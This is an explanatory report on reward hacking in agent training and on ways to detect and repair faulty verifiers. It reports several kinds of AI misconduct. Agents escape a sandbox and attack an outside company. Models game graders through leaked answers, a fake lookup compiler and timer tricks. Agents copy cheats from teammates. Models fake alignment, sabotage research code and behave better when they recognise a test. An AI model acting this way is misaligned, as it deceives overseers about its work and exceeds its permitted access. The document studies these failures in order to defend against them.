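OpenAI and Anthropic have both described failures by their own agents and changes to how they train them. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags also cover misbehaviour other than reward hacking, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better grading from that of the other changes.

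In the best-known incident, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 escaped an environment that was supposed to keep them offline and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement on 21 July.

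Anthropic's models also took unauthorized actions in cybersecurity tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached real computer systems because an outside company had misconfigured the test environment. In a separate test by the UK institute, which had deliberately provided internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic had switched off the models' cybersecurity safeguards for these evaluations. It blames poor operational security and two problems with the models, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". That willingness could result from rewards that score only whether the task succeeded, though Anthropic doesn't trace it to any particular reward. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent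 hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks.

An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, hacked two of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability in ways the company hadn't seen before. According to *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the findings, in one test the model moved work out of the part of a program that the grader timed, much like the kernel-writing systems that exploited faulty timers. In the other test, it trained a forecasting model on the grader's test data.

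Smaller developers report hacking too. *Tmax* (2026) presents an openly documented agent with 9 billion parameters that learned command-line tasks through reinforcement learning. In a light check of its runs on Terminal-Bench, the developers found two clear cases of hacking. In one, the agent used an internal secret it was supposed to work out. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it had to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both runs scored 0, so a search limited to successful runs would have missed them. The hacking was visible in the agent's written reasoning. In the first case, the agent called its solution cheating before submitting it.

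Such evidence is less reliable if the reward depends on the reasoning, because training can then favour reasoning that looks acceptable over reasoning that reveals a hack. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time.

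### Does learned hacking spread to other misbehaviour?

An agent that learns the bad habit of issuing store credit in place of refunds may also learn something more general, such as that breaking rules is rewarded. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to hack rewards, either in its prompt or through further training on synthetic documents, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming environments that Anthropic uses for its products.

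The model learned to exploit flaws in its rewards, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. It also tried to sabotage the study's own software when working on it as a coding agent.

Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Three remedies were effective:

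- preventing the hacking in the first place
- using more varied situations in safety training
- telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable, which the researchers call inoculation prompting

The last remedy leaves the hack in place but stops most of the spread. In the refund task, the training prompt could state that any refund that changes the order status is fine. The agent would still learn to issue store credit, but training would no longer reward it for going against its instructions, which plausibly explains why the remedy works. The remedy is limited because customers would still get store credit if the habit persisted without the prompt.

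The experiment began with a model that already knew about the hacks, so it is better evidence of what follows from learned hacking than of how often hacking arises. Outside researchers have had difficulty producing hacking through reinforcement learning at all. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports no progress with that method. Its researchers instead fine-tuned four open models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit to see whether the models would use other kinds. Khalifa and colleagues did find some transfer in small models, from rewriting tests to hard-coding answers, but both are ways of cheating on programming tasks and are far from sabotage.

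Faisal reports that an August 2026 study by Anthropic again found that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Both studies come from Anthropic, and independent replication at a similar scale would make the result more convincing.

Cheating can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

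Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. Most agents still copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. The effect also carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. The models' parameters did not change in these experiments, so the agents were responding to what they had read. Training on such runs with a verifier that accepts the cheat could make the copied behaviour permanent.

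### What a lower rate can mean

The fall from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test is some of the better evidence that training has improved, because both models come from the same developer and the test items are private. Better verifiers may have contributed, because a policy has fewer hacks to learn when the training tasks accept fewer wrong results.

Better verifiers in a benchmark remove opportunities to cheat, so the cheating rate can fall even if the model hasn't changed. For example, Terminal-Bench's maintainers revised 28 of the 89 tasks for the version that Roth and colleagues used, so a rate from the revised tasks isn't comparable with one from the originals.

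A more capable model may also need shortcuts less often. Since agents cheat more on harder tasks, a stronger model could cheat less than its predecessor on a fixed set of tasks, yet cheat just as readily when it gets stuck. Testing this requires raising the difficulty along with the model's ability. When peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader and a target score too high to reach easily, the model exploited the flaws.

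The model may also recognize the test. In one environment with a planted shortcut, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, went only from 57% to 53%. This is a single environment, and peralice has since become less sure of the original interpretation. Still, if a model cheats less when it recognizes a test, a low cheating rate on a benchmark may not carry over to ordinary work. In peralice's view, Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and the large improvement is confined to a recognizable kind of test.

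Even a low rate of hacking can matter in training. If an agent takes a shortcut in 0.8% of its attempts at a task, a group of 64 runs has a 40% chance of containing at least one shortcut. At 4.1%, the chance is 93%. On a task that the agent can't yet solve legitimately, if the verifier accepts one hack and the other 63 runs fail, the hack has a GRPO advantage of +7.9, so the update strongly reinforces it. Roth and colleagues found the most hacking on hard tasks like these.

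## Testing and repairing a reward

A designer can look for errors in a reward before training, correct for them during training, or measure their effects afterwards. Suppose the shop rewards its agent with the status check, which accepts run D's store credit. The table lists the main remedies in the order a designer would use them.

| Remedy | Procedure | Would it catch run D? |
| --- | --- | --- |
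| Deliberately bad runs | Write runs that should fail and score them | Only if one of them uses the wrong refund method |
| Test audit | Recheck the untrained agent's accepted runs with a stricter program | Only if that program compares the refund method |
| Grader hardening | Keep the answers and the grading code out of the agent's reach | No, because the agent used only its normal tools |
| Backup verifier | Recheck the rejected runs | No, because the status check accepts run D |
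| Noise correction | Adjust the rewards for known error rates | No, because all accepted runs get the same adjustment |
| Periodic trusted verifier | Use a better verifier for some updates | Yes, in those updates, if it compares the refund method |
| Audits of accepted runs | Have a person or a stronger verifier check a sample | Yes, if the sample includes a run like D |
| Held-out check | Score the trained agent with a check that was never the reward | Yes, if it compares the refund method, but only after the agent has learned the habit |

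The evidence for these remedies is thin. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested almost all of them on only one kind of error. Of the 58 studies they reviewed, only seven tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. The trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verifiers for agents in their survey, which covers work up to September 2026.

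Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in *Avalon-M1* how they repaired rewards while training a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of up to nine agents. They made 305 fixes to 114 training environments but didn't train a comparison model without the fixes, so nobody can tell how much they improved the result.

### Scoring deliberately bad runs

A designer can begin by writing runs that deserve no reward and checking what they score. One of these runs should do nothing. The status check passes this test because it gives Run C a score of 0. PROVE's reward fails a similar test because a run that looks up the customer and then stops earns 0.97 out of 1.30.

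Another way to test a reward is to submit the same answer to every test case and check the score. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to write a graphics driver, and compilation was supposed to fail in 93% of the visible test cases for compiling small graphics programs. The top three drivers scored 0.71 to 0.76, and earned about 80% of their points with a compiler that always reported failure. The best legitimate driver scored 0.37.

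Many of the fixes for this problem subtract the credit that a constant answer or a random guess would earn. For a task that involves accepting valid cases and rejecting invalid ones, the score becomes

$$J = \text{share of valid cases accepted} - \text{share of invalid cases accepted}.$$

This is the same $J$ that measures how well a verifier separates right runs from wrong ones. If 93% of the shop's customers weren't entitled to a refund, an agent that refused everyone would be right 93% of the time but have a $J$ of 0. Random guessing also gives a $J$ of 0 on average. One of the environments had instead multiplied the success rates on valid and invalid cases. This gave no credit for always giving the same answer, but a quarter of the credit for flipping a coin. A simulated guesser would have scored about 12,200 under that rule, eight times as much as a partly working reference program.

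The set of bad runs should also include padded runs, such as run B with its repeated lookups. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend that any reward for including the right items also penalize irrelevant ones. They also recommend choosing a verifier that scores too low over one that scores too high, if a designer has to choose between them.

Programs can generate bad runs in large numbers by altering good ones, a technique called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, made sets of 500 wrong tool calls with errors such as a wrong tool name, a wrong value or an extra field. Ray then added checks to a verifier one at a time:

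| Checks so far | Wrong calls accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Required parameters are present | 87.4% |
| Tool name is right | 74.8% |
| Argument values are right | 37.4% |
| No extra fields | 24.8% |
| No duplicate fields | 12.4% |
| Output contains only the call | 0% |

The check on argument values, which would catch run D, brought the largest improvement. The tests ran on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. The set contained no correct calls, so the experiment can't show how many correct calls the strictest version would reject. The tasks were also simple, and Ray didn't train a language model with any of the verifiers.

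### Auditing test suites

Hand-written bad runs contain only the mistakes that the designer thought of. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* therefore looks for mistakes that the model already makes. Before training, its audit samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model and runs them on both the reward's tests and a much larger set of tests. A task's leakiness is

$$\frac{\text{programs that pass the reward's tests but fail the extra tests}}{\text{programs that pass the reward's tests}}.$$

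This predicted fairly well where training would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80 in the main experiment. On the 77 training tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173 tasks. The result was similar for two other models, though all three had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the rewarded false positives, based on counting where they occurred, not on training with the repaired suites. In some of the worst cases, the extra tests were at fault because they rejected correct programs, so a repair has to consider both sets of tests. Programs written during training also revealed false positives on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit, so the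 audit is worth repeating as training continues.

A shop could use the same method by sampling 16 refund runs and comparing the status check's results with the full payment records. If the status check had accepted many runs that issued store credit instead of a refund, the designer would find the error before training reinforced it.

Language models can write the repairs, but the repairs need to be tested. Gupta and Joshi report that 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote in Rajan's study were defective and rejected the reference fix. A repair process that ran each new test before accepting it fixed nine of 11 hackable tasks for $3.60 in total.

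*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses three agents to automate the attack and repair of a verifier. One tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, another changes the verifier to block the attack, and a third checks that a legitimate solution still passes. The agents share their fixes across tasks, so a defence written for one task can protect others. Rajan reports that this method found hacks for 323 of 1,968 terminal tasks.

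### Keeping the answers and the grader out of reach

Better tests don't help if the agent can read the answers or change the grader. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* compared ordinary environments with hardened ones. Averaged over all models and tasks, hardening cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed about the same (83.2% and 82.8%). Protecting the evaluation code reduced exploits by 41.5% on its own, and limiting access to files reduced them by 36.9%. The experiment tested models that were already trained, so it doesn't show what an agent would learn from training in the hardened environments.

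Zarov and colleagues keep reference answers on a server that the agent can't reach, and copy hidden tests into the agent's workspace only when it submits its work. They still found that 60 environments had revealed part of the reference, usually through feedback or error messages. One coding environment listed the name of every hidden test after a failed submission.

When researchers blocked one shortcut, agents often found another. Some coding environments had left the official fix in the project's version history. After the researchers removed it, agents in 24 of 66 runs of one environment downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub. Those runs scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. Because some tasks need to download software, the researchers didn't cut off internet access but wrote network rules that allow ordinary packages and block the task's own code.

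Stricter environments can also reject legitimate work. The new checks blocked legitimate programs in several cases, so Zarov and colleagues recommend measuring how each restriction affects real runs and making blocks reversible.

### Inspecting runs during training

The same team audited between 10,000 and 100,000 runs every one to three days. It used programs to search for attempts to read grading files, downloads from code hosts, and groups of runs with exactly the same score. In a task to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for web programs, 53 of 225 runs had the same score, which an agent could earn by printing "error" for every input. The team also reconstructed the work in the three best runs of each environment to see what it did.

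One of these inspections found a fake compiler. To catch agents that had memorized outputs, the environment tested each compiler on copies of known programs, but it altered only the variable names and spacing. An agent used an existing compiler to record the right outputs, then wrote a program that looked them up, ignoring variable names and spacing. It passed on all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best genuine compiler scored 289. Deeper alterations, such as adding statements that do nothing, made the lookup fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues consider the complete solution to be new programs for every test.

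### Rechecking rejected answers

Using a model to recheck the answers that a rule-based checker rejects can also improve training. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a backup verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. A similar combination raised scores by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily produce a much better policy. The xVerify model was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the result by only 0.8 points.

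TinyV's developers didn't report how many false positives TinyV adds. If the policy learns to fool the backup model, the designer will have replaced a fairly harmless error with an exploitable one. One study reduced this danger by training a judge to reject short strings that had fooled it. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and none of the collapses seen with the original judge recurred. A new search still found strings that the improved judge accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

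### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and the designer knows their rates, the training code can correct for them on average. Let $\tilde r$ be the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0. The corrected reward is

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f_+}{J}, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-.$$

The refund checker randomly accepts 20% of wrong runs and rejects 10% of right ones, so the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted run and −0.29 for a rejected run. A right run then earns $0.9 \times 1.14 - 0.1 \times 0.29 = 1$ on average, and a wrong run earns 0, as with an error-free verifier. The correction also makes the reward noisier, because each verdict now has a larger effect. When $J$, which is 1 minus the two error rates, is 0.1, one wrong verdict changes the reward by 10.

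This correction shifts and scales every reward in the group equally, so GRPO's normalization would cancel it. The training code has to apply it after normalizing. Another version of the correction needs only the false negative rate, which a small model can estimate by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that this second version raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with planted false negatives that depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. It failed when the reference answers were wrong in ways that matched the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either version against an exploitable false positive.

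The formula can't distinguish run D from the correct runs. In the four-run group, the status check has an $f_+$ of 0.5 and an $f_-$ of 0, so $J$ is 0.5. Runs A, B and D all get a corrected reward of 1, and run C gets −1.

### Using a trusted verifier for some updates

If a reliable verifier is too slow or expensive to check every run, a designer can use it for only some updates. In the four-run group, run D's advantage is +0.58 with the status check and −1 with an error-free verifier. If the shop uses the error-free verifier for one update in ten, run D's advantage averages +0.42 and training still favours store credit. If it uses it for every second update, the average is −0.21. For this group, the average reaches zero when the error-free verifier handles about 37% of updates.

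Egashira and colleagues tested this remedy on the arithmetic tasks in which they had planted errors. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when the faulty verifier had only made accuracy level off, using an error-free verifier every ten steps was enough to keep the models improving, though they learned more slowly. Preventing a collapse required using the error-free verifier every two steps, and even then the models kept producing the trigger that earned the false reward.

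### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audits more selectively. Because the verifier's own verdicts can't reveal which accepted responses are wrong, their method, projected audit correction, has an independent auditor label some of them. Each update has five steps:

1. Score the sampled responses with the ordinary verifier, and estimate $g$, the direction of parameter change that raises the acceptance rate fastest.
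2. Audit some or all of the accepted responses.
3. Use the hacks found to estimate $h$, the direction that makes hacks more likely fastest.
4. Remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$:

$$h_\perp = h - \frac{g \cdot h}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\,g$$

5. Make the ordinary update, minus $\lambda h_\perp$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction.

Step 4 is the projection. The same model parameters produce every response, so pushing directly against $h$ can also make right responses less likely. A small correction along $h_\perp$ leaves the acceptance rate unchanged because $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$. If the verifier accepts every right response, each accepted response is either right or a hack, so any probability the correction takes from hacks must go to right responses.

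Meanwhile, the ordinary update may still make hacks more likely. With complete audits, the probability of a hack, $p_H$, changes at the rate

$$\dot p_H = g \cdot h - \lambda\,\lVert h_\perp \rVert^2,$$

so hacks decline and right responses increase if

$$\lambda\,\lVert h_\perp \rVert^2 > g \cdot h.$$

Suppose the refund agent refunds the card 40% of the time, issues store credit 30% of the time and sends a false message 30% of the time, with one parameter for each behaviour. The condition requires $\lambda$ to be above 0.40. For each unit of $\lambda$, the correction raises the card-refund parameter by 0.16, lowers the store-credit parameter by 0.18 and raises the false-message parameter by only 0.02. Without the projection, it would raise the false-message parameter by 0.09, making the false message more likely.

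The guarantee depends on the assumptions of the underlying theory of hacking and on accurate audits that cover every hack the policy produces. Partial audits can still work if the hacks they find point in nearly the same direction as all the hacks combined. To estimate that direction from a random quarter of the accepted responses, the training code gives each detected hack a weight of four. This estimate is correct on average but noisier than one from a full audit.

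Moya and colleagues tested the method on their digit-replacement task, in which ordinary GRPO had lowered accuracy from 30.5% to 2.2%. With corrections, the final accuracy was much higher:

| Correction | All accepted responses audited | Half audited | A quarter audited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With projection | 97.2% | 93.9% | 95.2% |
| Without projection | 98.4% | 97.2% | 96.1% |

The projection sped up learning. With full audits, accuracy after five rounds was 85.0% with the projection and 65.6% without it. But the projection didn't improve the final result, so most of the benefit in this experiment came from the audits. The hack was also simple, since the model only had to copy a hint, and the audits were error-free because they came from a program with the right answers.

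### How many labels "no human labels" may need

These results complicate the aim of training without human labels. A designer can rely on a program alone to score every run only if the program's errors don't matter much or the designer has other information about correctness. That information can come from people, a slower program or a stronger model.

The quarter audit used 72 labels for 320 responses, compared with 293 for the full audit. At that rate, the 5.3 million outputs in R1-Zero's training would need about 1.2 million audits. A large training run might need a much smaller share, but this experiment can't show how small. Targeting the audits may also help. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of models trained on their own majority answers, in which obtaining labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted the problems, but not when they chose them at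 random.

For the refund task, a person who audits a few accepted runs and notices the store credit should add a check for the refund method to the verifier, which costs less than continuing to pay for audits. Continuing to correct the reward through audits makes more sense when people can recognize a mistake but can't write a program to detect it.

### Checks that are never used as rewards

A held-out check scores the trained agent on something its reward didn't measure, preferably on new tasks. For the refund agent, it could compare the payment record with the customer's request. If the training reward rises and the held-out score falls, the agent has learned to exploit the reward.

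Such a check can reveal a badly chosen goal as well as a faulty verifier. In one study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, a strong judge scored responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The number of unmet criteria it wrongly credited didn't rise during training, so it seemed reliable. But other judges, comparing responses without the rubric, preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The rubric had left out something that made those responses better.

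A judge held out for evaluation may have the same weaknesses as the judge used in training. In one study, a policy trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger held-out judge. A different kind of check, such as a database comparison, is less likely to share those weaknesses.

The held-out score should also be split into separate parts. On real permission rules, Arunkumar and colleagues' model that padded its output had the best overall score, but its precision was 0.702, tied for the lowest, which revealed the padding. Average accuracy can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, while average accuracy held steady or rose.

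### What to report

Studies often describe their verifiers too briefly for others to reproduce the errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol and base each item on findings from their survey. The table gives its main items with an example of why each matters:

| Subject | What to report | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier | Version, settings and the separate grader used for evaluation | The method of extracting answers can change scores on MATH by up to 10 points |
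| Verifier errors | False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | One verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but 17% from a stronger one |
| Training | A trusted score beside the reward, the best and final versions of the model, and several random seeds | With one logic checker, the reward and the true score separated after about 250 steps |
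| Evaluation | Several model families, new benchmarks, results for each type of problem and a comparison with random rewards | Random rewards raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, and correct rewards raised it by 29.1 |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward agrees with known answers | In one run, agreement fell from about 80% to 48% while the reward kept rising |
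| Data | Checked reference answers, and the verifier's verdicts and code | About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval are wrong |

The comparison with random rewards shows how much a model can improve without learning from correct verdicts. Researchers disagree about the cause of the 21.4-point gain. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model could do so in only 3.8%.

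The protocol mainly covers whether verdicts are correct. It has no item for the weights of a combined reward, so a paper on agents could follow it and still omit the penalty for a tool call.
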